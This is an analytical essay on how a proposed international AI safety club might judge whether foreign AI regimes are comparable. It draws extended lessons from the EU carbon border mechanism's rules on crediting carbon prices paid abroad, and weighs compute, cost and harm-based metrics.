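# Judging whether a foreign AI safety regime is comparable enough for club access

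## What a club would have to decide about a foreign AI regime

An AI safety club is a proposed arrangement in which a group of states hold AI developers to common safety rules and give one another benefits that outsiders do not get. The benefits under discussion are mostly access to markets, to the specialised chips used to train large models, and to the models themselves. To get these benefits, a country that stayed out, or the developers based there, would have to show that they work under rules about as protective as the club's, and someone in the club would have to decide whether to believe them.

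That person or body would examine a regime, meaning a country's laws on AI safety, the regulators who apply them, their record of enforcement and any official testing of models. Most of the proposals concentrate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### Why anyone proposes a club

Regulatory arbitrage means moving work to a place where the rules are weaker while still serving customers where they are stricter. Suppose country A requires independent testing before a developer releases a powerful model, and country B requires nothing. A developer in A can set up a subsidiary in B, release the model from there and sell access over the internet to customers in A. Country A then loses some business, and its testing requirement doesn't protect it from the model.

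*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that people can reach many models online from anywhere, and that running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. A model can also cause harm in a country where it isn't sold, because somebody could use it elsewhere to design a biological agent and then release the agent there. It is harder to say how many developers would move. A frontier training run needs large data centres, a lot of electricity and scarce staff, so developers could probably shift the legal home of a release more easily than the training itself.

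Climate policy has long had the same difficulty, and the economist William Nordhaus proposed a club to solve it in his 2015 article *Climate Clubs*. Every country gains when others cut emissions, so each has a reason to leave the cutting to others. Nordhaus modelled what happens when countries can join or leave a climate agreement freely. Without penalties on non-members, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little. With a fairly small tariff on imports from non-members, a large coalition with substantial cuts became stable, because the tariff gave countries a reason to join.

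Nordhaus proposed a simple entry test for his climate club. A country qualified if its domestic carbon price reached an agreed minimum, which he illustrated with $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide. It could use a tax or a market in emission permits, since both produce a price. He also kept the penalty deliberately crude, with a single percentage tariff on everything a non-member exported to the club, so that nobody had to work out the carbon content of each shipment. The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), which charges importers for the emissions embedded in certain goods, also relies on prices per tonne when it credits a carbon price paid abroad. AI safety has no such common unit, so a club could not add up a country's duties, such as reporting accidents and protecting models from theft, and compare the total with another country's.

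A club that restricts outsiders has to decide who counts as one. It could restrict every country that has not signed up. That rule is easy to administer, but it punishes a non-member with excellent rules and spares a member that signed and did nothing. The club could instead admit its allies, but then the restriction would have little to do with safety. If the aim is to stop arbitrage, the club has to judge countries by their conduct, so it needs a way to compare a foreign regime with its own.

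### The proposals for AI

Trager and colleagues have worked out the most detailed version. They want states to create an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for overseeing frontier AI and certify whole countries, or jurisdictions, against them. Domestic regulators would continue to deal with developers. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified jurisdictions, which would cover products made with AI models as well as the models themselves. States could also refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions.

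A further option is to require a state to write these restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. Sanctions usually weaken because each state would rather leave the burden of imposing them to the others. Under this option, a state that stopped enforcing the restrictions would lose its own market access, so states could avoid enforcing them only by acting together.

The model for this is civil aviation, where countries already judge one another's safety regimes and close their markets to airlines from countries that fall short. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight doesn't meet the international standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. Trager and colleagues note that China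 and the European Union have related policies. Aviation regulators have an agreed standard to judge against. The AI scheme presupposes one too, since Trager and colleagues propose it for when states have reached enough consensus on minimum rules. But they also suggest that a smaller set of states might start first. Those states would have only their own rules to judge by, and they would be applying them to regimes that other governments had designed differently.

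In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that AI systems are making work cheap to do, while checking it still takes expensive human time. Firms therefore gain by deploying systems that nobody has properly checked, and much of the resulting risk falls on other people. They favour a liability regime in which firms that deploy highly autonomous systems would post financial guarantees in proportion to their scale and the harm they could do. Regulators would require standard incident reports and auditable records so that insurers could price the risk. A country that did this would become what they call a "high-trust zone", as opposed to a low-verification jurisdiction.

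Catalini and colleagues concede that policy cannot fully contain effects that cross borders, and that private insurers may be unable to cover the systemic effects of the most advanced systems. Suppose one country relied on insurance and lawsuits, as they advise, while a club of other countries relied on testing before release. The club would have to decide whether insurance and lawsuits protect the public about as well as a licence does, and it could not settle that by comparing the two statutes.

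The third proposal is *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. It calls for a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules. At home, the essay proposes mandatory third-party testing of powerful models for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three) and would let the government block a model's release. The coalition would start with like-minded states and later admit others "prepared to meet the coalition's standards".

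Besides safety rules, Amodei's standards include mutual defence, economic cooperation and a refusal to use AI for repression. A country could test its models rigorously but fail on surveillance, or be a well-run democracy with no AI safety law. Anyone who had to give a single verdict on all these standards would be judging political alignment as much as AI safety. In the passage on the coalition, Amodei doesn't name a body that would do the judging.

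Amodei's later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), puts more weight on developers. It calls for them to accept embedded evaluators (outside inspectors with access like an employee's), then for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and only then for agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei also wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", a line quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. This is in tension with a club that any country can join by improving its own rules. If members gain from excluding a rival, they have a motive to judge its regime inadequate whatever its merits.

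Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects to the June proposal on two grounds. First, checks for danger have to reach the places where the danger is, but a closed coalition sees best into countries it already trusts. Second, countries that had no part in writing the rules have little reason to accept them. He would rather build verification through the United Nations, though he admits the record is discouraging. Talks on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 after a decade of work. His objections seem strongest against a coalition that admits states by alliance. A published test of conduct would at least show outsiders what they had to do, but it would not give them a say in drafting it, and the club would still need to see inside a country that might not want inspections.

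All of these schemes remain proposals. At the end of November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed as progress Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators, a White House accord that advocates similar steps across the industry, and an incident hotline between the United States and China. None of these makes market access depend on the quality of a foreign country's safety rules, and the list does not include a working club of the kind that Trager and colleagues describe. American export controls do restrict China's access to chips, but on national security grounds, and China could not get them lifted by passing a better AI safety law. Some trade or chip agreement may contain a safety condition that has drawn little notice.

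### What "comparable" would mean

A club that did exist would face regimes that differ in kind as well as in strictness:

- The European Union has a binding statute, the AI Act, which places safety duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models and lets the European Commission fine them.
- The US federal government has no general statute on frontier AI safety and works through executive orders, export controls and voluntary agreements with developers.
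- Several US states, among them California and New York, have passed transparency laws that make large developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.
- The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute and relies on its existing regulators and on a government institute that tests models with the developers' cooperation.
- China makes providers of certain public services register their algorithms or models with the internet regulator, a procedure known as filing, in some cases after a security assessment.

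Whether any of these matches another depends on how close a match the club wants. Usage varies between fields, but it helps to distinguish three standards. Rules are *identical* when they impose the same obligations. They are *equivalent* when they differ in form but each important obligation has a counterpart that does the same job, so one set can substitute for the other. A formal finding of this is called an equivalence decision. Regimes are *comparable* when they achieve roughly the same protection overall, even if they share few obligations and one is strong where the other is weak.

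Amodei's proposal would require a qualified third party to test a model for four dangers. A foreign law with the same threshold, the same four tests and the same power to block release would be identical. If a foreign ministry ran the tests itself, covered the same dangers and could also stop a release, its rule would be equivalent. A country with no testing requirement might still have a comparable regime if liability were so heavy that insurers refused to cover any developer who had not tested thoroughly. To find out, the club would have to learn what insurers there demand and what developers actually do.

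A requirement that foreign rules be identical to the club's would be easy to apply, but it would disqualify nearly every country, probably including some of the club's own prospective members. Requiring comparable rules is fairer to countries that chose a different policy instrument, though comparability is much harder to establish and leaves judges more room to reach the conclusion they prefer.

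### What to measure, whom to judge, who decides

A club would first have to choose what to measure, because nobody can observe a regime's safety directly. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short science brief, reports that many properties of frontier models are difficult to verify even for their own developers, and that techniques for studying a model's inner workings cannot yet reliably prove anything about them to another party. It considers it more promising to check how much computing power developers use, which indicates much more about the scale of their activity than about how careful they are.

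So the club would work from indirect evidence. Legal texts set out what developers must do, and enforcement records show whether a regulator has ever made a developer comply. Governance indices grade or rank countries on how they govern AI, usually by combining many indicators. Safety tests, or evaluations, show what a particular model could do, or how well its safeguards held, under particular conditions. Developers also publish commitments, mainly safety frameworks that state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A third-party audit can check whether a developer follows its framework.

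A country's laws and its practice can easily differ. A country may copy a strict law and never apply it. The result is paper equivalence, in which the laws of two countries match but their practice does not. The Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, allows for this by examining both what a country's laws say and how effectively authorities carry them out. Trager and colleagues take the Task Force as one of their models.

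A club would also have to decide whether to judge countries or individual developers. Trager and colleagues would certify countries. In the Forest Stewardship Council's system for timber, accredited bodies instead audit individual firms and their projects. The two approaches give different results when a careful developer works under a lax government, or a careless one under a strict government. Certifying a country would cover its careless developers too, while certifying one developer would reveal little about others in the same country.

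The club would also have to settle who judges the foreign regime. It could be each importing state, a committee of members, or an international body. Ryan wants an authority whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition. Trager and colleagues worry that states might use the organisation for political ends, or use its inspections to get at the technology of leading developers. A foreign government that refuses inspectors may therefore be hiding weak practice or protecting valuable secrets, and outsiders cannot tell which from the refusal alone.

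Whoever decides could mistakenly admit a lax regime or exclude a sound one. Admitting a lax regime reopens the route for arbitrage, with the club's approval. Developers can move there and keep their customers, buyers have less reason to ask questions, and members that bear the cost of stricter rules will question whether to keep them. Excluding a sound regime deprives people of useful products and chips without improving safety. It also weakens the incentive that Nordhaus's argument depends on, because a government that expects to be excluded whatever it does has no reason to improve its rules to gain access.

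If the club raises the bar for admission, it will wrongly admit fewer countries but wrongly exclude more. Only better evidence reduces both mistakes, and how sure the adjudicator must be before admitting a country depends on which mistake would do more harm. A country that is wrongly excluded will complain at once and produce documents, while one that is wrongly admitted will keep quiet, and the mistake may not surface until one of its models causes an accident. An adjudicator who learns mainly from complaints will therefore hear much more about excessive strictness than about laxity.

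## How the EU's carbon border charge treats foreign climate policy

The EU has already had to decide which foreign climate rules to credit at its border. Since 1 January 2026, its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) has charged importers for the greenhouse gases that foreign factories emitted in making certain goods. Importers may deduct a carbon price that the producer has paid at home. The European Commission did not settle what counts as a carbon price until November 2026. Its rules let importers deduct what the producer paid per tonne of emissions, but not the cost of complying with regulations, however strict.

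### From emissions to a bill

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) extends its Emissions Trading System (ETS) to imports. Under the ETS, European factories and power stations must hand in one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU limits the supply of allowances and companies trade them, so emitting has a price. A steelmaker outside the EU doesn't face that price, so it could undercut European producers, or a European company could move its furnaces abroad. Either way, emissions would shift to another country instead of falling. This shift is called carbon leakage and is the climate counterpart of regulatory arbitrage.

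The charge applies to iron and steel, cement, fertilisers, aluminium, electricity and hydrogen. An importer first calculates the goods' embedded emissions. Bledsoe, Brisson and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Latham & Watkins, divide these into direct emissions from production and indirect emissions from generating the electricity the producer used. The total can also include emissions from precursors, the materials that went into the product. A foreign plant can supply measured and verified figures. Without them, the importer uses default values that the Commission publishes.

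The importer owes one certificate for every tonne of embedded emissions. The Commission sets the certificate price from the results of ETS auctions. SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* (2026) gives prices of €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026 and €75.28 for the second. Importers can start buying certificates for their 2026 imports in February 2027.

Article 9 of the CBAM regulation, which the EU adopted in 2023, reduces the number of certificates an importer must surrender if someone has "effectively paid" a carbon price in the country of origin. *Recognizing Third-Country Carbon Prices Under the European CBAM* (Fischer and Mehling, 2026) quotes the regulation's narrow definition of a carbon price. The payment must be a tax, levy or fee, or take the form of emission allowances, and the amount must depend on the greenhouse gases released during production.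 The definition therefore excludes the cost of complying with a law that requires steelmakers to install cleaner furnaces.

### What counts as a price paid abroad

Article 9 left the details to the Commission, which released draft implementing rules on 13 May 2026 and took comments until 10 June. The final version, Implementing Regulation 2026/2498, keeps most of the draft. The Commission signed it on 5 November and published it on 16 November, and it applies from the start of the year, according to Báo Mới's *EU ban hành quy định về khấu trừ giá carbon đã trả* (2026), a Vietnamese news report.

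The draft accepted carbon taxes and binding emissions trading systems that place obligations on every operator in the relevant sector without discrimination. Fastmarkets' *EU draft lays down rules on how prices paid abroad affect CBAM* noted that it set criteria but named no schemes. The final act adds a list of 36 schemes in 24 countries and territories, according to Báo Mới's *EU quy định chi tiết về CBAM*, including China, India, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and some American states. Vietnam, which is piloting a carbon market, is not on the list. The Commission will assess unlisted schemes and can add them by amending the regulation.

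A scheme must also cover both exports and goods sold at home, as SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* explains. Otherwise a government could charge a carbon price only on the steel it ships to Europe. Fischer and Mehling say that exports to the EU are commonly between 1 and 6 per cent of a foreign country's output, so such a price would leave nearly all the emissions unpriced.

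A place on the list does not by itself earn a deduction. The deduction covers only what the producer paid after any free allowances, exemptions, reduced rates and refunds. Suppose allowances abroad trade at €40, and a steel plant emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel. For each tonne of steel, its government gives it 1.5 allowances free and it buys the remaining half-allowance for €20. The plant has paid an average of €10 per tonne emitted, so the deduction is based on €10 rather than the €40 market price.

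China's carbon market is on the EU's list, but only the allowances that companies buy with real money can count towards a deduction, according to Caixin's *中国碳市场获欧盟“碳关税”认可 但免费配额不计入抵扣* (2026). Vietnam would gain little from being listed before the end of 2028, because its pilot gives out all allowances free until then. If two countries had identical emissions trading laws but one auctioned its allowances and the other gave them away, their exporters would get very different deductions. In this narrow field, the EU is therefore fairly well protected against foreign rules that match its own only on paper.

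The netting has one large exception. Under the draft, subsidies paid from carbon revenue do not reduce the recognised price if they help plants cut emissions. The subsidy scheme must be open to all plants that pay the carbon price, the authority's decision must be public, and the money must go towards cutting emissions at the plant that receives it. Báo Mới reports a similar exception in the final act. A government may therefore charge its steelmakers and return much of the money through qualifying subsidies. Somebody has to judge whether a subsidy really serves to reduce emissions, which receipts alone cannot establish.

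Carbon credits caused a longer argument. A credit represents a tonne of emissions avoided or removed by a project outside the scheme, such as one that protects a forest, and many schemes let companies use credits to cover part of what they owe. The draft counted the price paid for domestic credits up to the home scheme's limit. It accepted international credits only if they met Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, which covers trade in emission reductions between countries, and only up to 10 per cent of the emissions the plant reported under its home scheme. If a plant reported 100,000 tonnes and covered 15,000 of them with international credits, the price it paid for 10,000 would count and the other 5,000 would be priced at zero. The final act keeps the 10 per cent limit.

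To claim an actual price, the foreign plant's operator writes a carbon price report in English on the Commission's template and attaches the plant's verified emissions report, tax or allowance records and any letters about rebates. An independent certifier must then give reasonable assurance that the figures are right, which requires more checking than the limited assurance the EU accepts in company sustainability reports. The certifier must reject the report if it contains an uncorrected error above 5 per cent of the effective price, or 50 cents on a price of €10 per tonne.

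The final act delayed the requirement for certifiers to issue their reports through the EU's online registry by a month, to 1 February 2027. It also lets existing emissions verifiers certify prices for 2026 and 2027 without separate accreditation. Importers can avoid the paperwork by using a default carbon price published by the Commission, and they must use it if they declared default emissions. The Commission must also review the regulation, no later than 2027 according to SteelOrbis but no earlier than 2027 according to Báo Mới.

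### One tonne of steel

In a simplified case, making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a certificate costs €75, and European steelmakers get no free allowances. In reality, they still get a great many, and the EU lowers importers' bills to match while it phases the allowances out, so the actual bills for 2026 are much smaller.

If the foreign producer has paid no carbon price, the importer owes 2 × 75 = €150. If the producer has effectively paid €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer owes 2 × (75 − 10) = €130. The official formula gives the same result in certificates. The €20 the producer has paid on this tonne of steel is worth about 0.27 certificates (20 ÷ 75), so the importer surrenders roughly 1.73 certificates instead of 2.

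Together the producer and the importer have still paid €150, of which €20 went to the foreign scheme. The deduction therefore changes which treasury gets the money without making the steel cheaper to sell in Europe. This gives foreign governments a reason to introduce a carbon price.

Now suppose that the foreign government has no carbon price but requires cleaner furnaces, and that emissions fall to 1.5 tonnes. The importer cannot deduct the cost of the furnaces, but the charge is based on measured emissions, so it falls to 1.5 × 75 = €112.50. That is €37.50 less than before the regulation and €17.50 less than for the steel that was subject to a carbon price. The foreign government would have had to charge €18.75 per tonne to lower the bill as much with a carbon price alone, if emissions had stayed at 2 tonnes.

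The charge rewards only measured improvements. If an importer declares default emissions, new furnaces do not lower its bill. Bledsoe and colleagues note that default values are the normal basis for indirect emissions. A country that cleaned up its power stations by regulation would therefore probably see little benefit on those emissions until the Commission revised its defaults.

### The dispute over policies without a price

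The practical argument for crediting only carbon prices is that payments leave records. A certifier can match a tax receipt with a bank transfer. The cost of a regulation is harder to verify because it depends on what the company would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

Agreeing on what a policy cost would not settle how much to deduct. Suppose everyone accepts that the furnace rule added €30 to the cost of a tonne of steel. That is €60 per tonne of carbon dioxide if divided by the half tonne the rule avoided, €20 if divided by the 1.5 tonnes that remain, and €15 if divided by the original 2 tonnes. Deducting these amounts as if they were carbon prices would give bills of €22.50, €82.50 and €90 respectively. There is a case for each method, and an exporting government would presumably argue for the first.

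European producers also get no credit for what they spend on cutting emissions. A European steelmaker that spent the same €30 on cleaner furnaces would still need allowances for the remaining 1.5 tonnes, bringing its total to €142.50, the same as for the foreign steel. Fischer and Mehling treat this kind of symmetry with the ETS as a first principle of CBAM. This symmetry is a better answer to the complaint of double charging than an appeal to simplicity.

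The symmetry is weaker where a regulation is expensive. If the furnaces had cost €60 per tonne of steel, the €37.50 saved on certificates would not have covered them. A European company could have kept its old furnaces and bought allowances, while the foreign company was legally required to replace its furnaces. The EU might reply that European companies also have to follow environmental rules on top of the ETS, without a refund for the cost.

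Fischer and Mehling defend the requirement of a binding domestic carbon price mainly because of its effect on other governments. Between 2019, when the EU first announced CBAM, and August 2025, the number of carbon pricing schemes outside the EU rose from 32 to 57. They also cite research in which countries with more trade exposed to CBAM were more likely to adopt carbon pricing. This is decent evidence of influence, though some of the new schemes would surely have appeared anyway, and the count doesn't measure how strict they are. *Carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, calls it a key question whether CBAM will lead to stricter schemes abroad.

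Fischer and Mehling's second argument, about leakage, concerns producers who would buy credits only for their European sales. A producer decides where to invest based on its average costs across everything it makes, so paying for carbon only on exports to Europe leaves its advantage intact. The same reasoning supports counting regulation, because a furnace rule raises costs on a plant's whole output and could easily raise them more than an emissions trading system that gives away most of its allowances.

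A fixed definition should also leave governments less to bargain over, though the history of the credits limit suggests that some bargaining remains. In December 2025 the Commission proposed to consider international credits. Mohammed Chahim, who led the file in the European Parliament's environment committee, called that discussion "premature and counterproductive", and by the end of May 2026 the member states had also dropped the passage on credits from their text. The Commission kept its 10 per cent allowance anyway, under powers it already had. That dispute was about one percentage, but if regulations counted, every exporting country could open negotiations over its whole body of climate law.

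Opponents of the price-only rule point out that a cut in emissions has the same effect on the atmosphere whichever policy a government uses to achieve it. In 2021, Ian Parry and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund proposed a minimum carbon price among large emitters, which countries could also meet with other policies that achieved an equivalent cut. The United States, which has no national carbon price, took a similar position in talks with the EU on steel and aluminium that began in 2021. It favoured tariffs based on how much carbon a producer emitted per tonne of metal. The two sides missed their 2023 deadline for a deal.

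Trade law gives the opponents some support. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeals body ruled against how the United States applied its ban on shrimp from countries whose fleets endangered sea turtles, partly because the United States required those countries to adopt essentially the same rules as its own. In 2001 the appeals body accepted a revised version that admitted shrimp from countries whose programmes were comparably effective. It is unclear how far this reasoning would apply to CBAM, which charges for measured emissions rather than banning imports.

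The poorest countries have a separate complaint, since they emit little and many of them lack the institutions to run a carbon market. In 2019, forty-four least developed countries produced only about 1.1 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry. Fischer and Mehling found no way in the draft for a country without its own carbon price to get a deduction. They support the price requirement for other countries but would exempt this group and let its exporters use Article 6 credits instead.

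### Other ways to define equivalence

These disputes come from different ideas of what it means for two climate policies to match. The table applies each idea to steel from the country with the furnace rule.

| What the judge compares | Result for the steel | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price paid | No deduction, but a bill of €112.50 because emissions fell | Misses the cost of every policy without a price |
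| Estimated cost of the policy | A bill between €22.50 and €90 | Depends on the method and on a guess about what companies would have done otherwise |
| Emissions of the product | Entry if 1.5 tonnes is below a set limit, or a charge on the excess | Producers can send their cleanest goods and change nothing else |
| Emissions cut by the whole country | Credit if the cut matches what a carbon price would have achieved | Needs a model of the economy under a policy it never had |
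| Effort relative to income | A lower price counts as full payment if the country is poor | Somebody has to set the scale |
| Membership of a joint carbon market | No charge, if the country also joined such a market | Suits only governments willing to share rules |

Fischer and Mehling illustrate the fifth idea with a certificate price of €80 and a least developed country whose exporters would owe nothing more after paying €20. The €20 would rise over time. The amount is a political choice, although officials could tie it to something measurable such as income per head.

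The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) regulation, published on EUR-Lex, allows an exemption for countries linked to the EU's emissions trading system (ETS), provided they give no rebates beyond those the EU gives. Britain is about to take this route by linking its carbon market to the EU's from 1 January 2028, according to Centre for Aviation's *EU and UK finalise negotiations to link emissions trading systems* (2026). Companies will then be able to use British and European allowances interchangeably. The British government gets a say while the EU shapes new ETS policy, but it has to keep its own rules aligned as the EU's change. This kind of exemption comes close to requiring identical rules.

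Britain's own border charge starts on 1 January 2027. In a 2024 consultation, the British government proposed to credit only explicit carbon prices, meaning carbon taxes and emissions trading. Like the EU, it left out the cost of regulation. SteelOrbis' *UK plans CBAM exemptions for EU, EEA and Switzerland from January 2027* (2026) describes relief for goods that have borne an "eligible carbon price". Britain will exempt European goods from the first day, a year before the British and EU carbon markets are linked, while the EU will exempt British goods only once the link is working.

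### What carries over to AI

An AI club could copy either half of this design. It could test the model itself and admit or restrict it based on the result, regardless of which law its developer worked under. Or it could look for a common unit for comparing safety rules, such as safety spending or the cost of insurance, just as carbon policies can be compared in euros per tonne. If it found no such unit but still wanted to credit foreign rules, it would face the same kind of choice as an official deciding between €22.50 and €90, with less data.

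Product testing can also help a club avoid quarrels. The EU does not have to declare a foreign furnace law good or bad. It charges for 1.5 tonnes of emissions and lets the foreign government choose how to reach that figure.

AI safety differs from carbon pricing in several ways. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a verifier can add tonnes together. The dangers of AI differ in kind, so they can't be added up this way. A model that reliably refuses to help with biological weapons does not offset one that thieves can easily copy.

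Timing is another problem. CBAM verifiers count emissions that a plant has already released by the time its steel reaches port. Most of the harm an AI model might do is still in the future, and it depends on who uses the model and how they modify it. CBAM has a smaller version of this problem with international credits. The EU has to accept them now, although nobody can check until after 2030, and in some cases 2035, whether the selling countries made the matching corrections to their own climate accounts. The Commission limited that uncertainty to 10 per cent of a plant's emissions, whereas an AI club would face it in every decision.

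An error in measuring emissions changes the carbon charge proportionally. If a verifier overstates emissions by 3 per cent, the importer pays 3 per cent too much before any deduction. Most of the AI proposals would either admit or exclude a country or model, so a small error near the threshold can reverse the outcome. The financial guarantees that Catalini and colleagues suggest would be closer to a graduated charge, since they would grow with the harm a system could do, but someone would have to estimate that harm first.

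It would also be hard to follow AI through a supply chain, as Trager and colleagues' import ban would require. Even for carbon, the EU began mostly with raw materials. A provisional deal, which the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) announced on 1 December, will extend the charge to 417 further products in 2028. The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to tighten carbon rules with new taxes on imports* describes these as goods with a lot of CBAM material and only minor processing. The deal also includes measures against resource shuffling, which means sending the clean product to Europe and the rest elsewhere. An inspector can weigh the steel in a bracket but could not tell from the metal whether an engineer had designed it with an unsafe foreign model.

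CBAM needs templates, default values and accredited certifiers because many plants export to the EU. An AI club would have an easier job in this respect, since only a handful of companies build frontier models. It could spend months examining each one if the companies and their governments gave it access.

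## Whether one number could measure AI safety rules

After examining a foreign regime, a club would still have to decide whether it was comparable, and a single number would make that much easier. An official could compare the regime's number with the club's own, and a government that fell short would know by how much. Four quantities look like candidates for such a number in AI safety: the cost of complying with the rules, the computing power developers use in training, the harm the rules prevent, and the price of insuring a developer against claims.

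### What a carbon price gets right

A carbon price has five features that make it usable as a yardstick. It has one unit, money per tonne of carbon dioxide. That unit tracks the harm, since every tonne does the same damage. Companies have a reason to emit less because they pay the price. An outsider can check the payments against receipts. Payments can also be added across firms. If one steelworks pays €10 a tonne on 100,000 tonnes and another pays the same rate on 50,000, together they have paid €1.5 million on 150,000 tonnes.

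A single price is also easier to negotiate. The economist Martin Weitzman wanted climate negotiations to use an instrument that keeps costs down, has one dimension with a natural focal point, and works against narrow self-interest. In *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help*, he contrasts a uniform price with national emission quotas, which require *n* countries to agree on *n* different numbers. A country that argues for a generous quota helps only itself, but one that argues for a lower uniform price also weakens other countries' reason to cut emissions and loses the benefit of those cuts.

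Even so, a carbon price is a poor measure of everything a country does about climate change. Aldy and Pizer (2016), in *Alternative Metrics for Comparing Domestic Climate Change Mitigation Efforts*, set four criteria for a good measure of national effort. It should be *comprehensive*, covering all of a country's climate policies and leaving out changes that policy didn't cause. It should be *measurable*, based on things people can observe, and *replicable*, so that another analyst with the same public information gets the same answer. It should also be *universal*, working for as many countries as possible. Aldy, Pizer and Akimoto (2016), in *Comparing emissions mitigation efforts across countries*, treat replicability as part of measurability, which leaves three criteria.

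Aldy and Pizer tried six measures, and none met all the criteria. Carbon prices leave out regulations and often cover only some emissions. In 2009, for instance, Norway taxed petrol at $58 per tonne of carbon dioxide but exempted coal. The EU avoids much of this problem at its border because it looks only at the carbon price a producer paid on particular goods, whereas an AI club would want to judge the whole regime.

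Climate economists can at least try to express different policies as one number. *A Framework for Comparing Climate Mitigation Effort Across Countries* (Black, Minnett and colleagues, 2022) converts the G20 countries' different climate policies into carbon price equivalents. This is possible because a fuel tax and an efficiency standard both change the number of tonnes emitted. The duties in an AI safety law have no such quantity in common.

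### Compliance cost

Cost is the natural measure to try first. Aldy and Pizer rate it as the best measure of effort because it can cover every policy, and analysts can divide it by national income to compare large and small countries. For AI, cost is also directly relevant to arbitrage. If one country's safety rules cost a developer 2 per cent of its revenue and another's cost 0.1 per cent, the gap is a fair guide to how much the developer could save by moving.

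A cost measure is a much worse guide to safety, because a wasteful rule scores high. *The Road to Paris and Beyond*, a shorter Resources article on the same climate research, says such a measure risks "rewarding costly but ineffective policies". Aldy and Pizer give the example of Germany, where solar subsidies in 2010 cost roughly €540 for each tonne of carbon dioxide they avoided, and wind subsidies cost €62. An allowance in the EU's carbon market averaged €8 in 2012. The solar figure reflected some real effort and some ineffectiveness, and the number alone doesn't show how much of each.

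The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose two governments require the same test of whether a model can help with biological weapons. One accepts a single report that costs $1 million, while the other makes the developer repeat the work for three agencies in three formats, at a cost of $4 million. Measured by cost, the second regime is four times as strict, even though the test is the same.

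A testing law adds little cost in a country whose developers already test thoroughly, so a measure based on cost would score that country lower than a neighbour with the same law and careless developers. Some useful rules may even have a negative cost. Aldy and Pizer point out that a country can cut emissions and grow faster by abolishing fuel subsidies. Similarly, a rule that made a developer secure its models might save the developer from an expensive theft.

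A cost-based comparison can account for waste by estimating the cheapest way to get the same result and comparing that with the actual cost. In climate policy, the result is measured in tonnes of emissions avoided. An AI club would first have to measure how much safety each regime had produced, and if it could do that, it would have little need for the cost figure.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph's article for the World Economic Forum, makes the best case for using it as the single measure. Cloud companies already meter, log and bill compute, so an outsider could verify it much as an inspector measures emissions at a smokestack.

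Christoph proposes a market in compute permits. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs, and developers would trade permits under the cap. Independent evaluators would examine each developer's safeguards and set a multiplier that raised or lowered the number of permits the developer needed. To illustrate with invented numbers, a run of 10²⁶ operations might need permits for 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations if the safeguards were good and 1.5 × 10²⁶ if they were poor.

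Only the multiplier in that sum contains information about safety, and evaluators would have to judge it for themselves. Christoph concedes that "Compute is not harm" and treats the permits as one layer of governance among several.

The thresholds in two US rules, listed in Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs*, suggest that compute is far from being a common unit of danger. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration rescinded, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese technology companies prohibits certain deals involving models above 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ for biological models. The order therefore treated one operation on biological data as equivalent to a thousand ordinary ones, while the Treasury rule treats it as equivalent to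 ten. The two rules have different purposes, but a common unit would need an agreed ratio between the two kinds of operation.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's main criticism is that compute thresholds will always catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Through distillation, a developer can train a capable model with little compute by using the outputs of a larger one. More efficient designs can also reduce the compute needed. Google DeepMind's Griffin performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as much text. Developers might also stop training just below a threshold to avoid regulation, which could leave them with a more error-prone model.

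Compute is still useful for deciding which models a law should cover. The EU sets the threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models at 10²⁵ operations, while California and New York use 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore normally fall under the European duties but outside the main definition in both states. A club could calculate what share of large training runs each regime covers. That figure would be fairly easy to check, but it wouldn't measure how much the covered developers had to do.

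### Expected harm avoided

A club cares about how much harm a regime prevents. In principle, this is simple to calculate. Expected harm is the probability of each way AI models could hurt people, multiplied by the damage it would do, and added up across all of them. The harm prevented is the expected harm without the rules minus the expected harm with them. Licensing and liability systems would both be scored on the harm they prevented, so wasted effort would not count.

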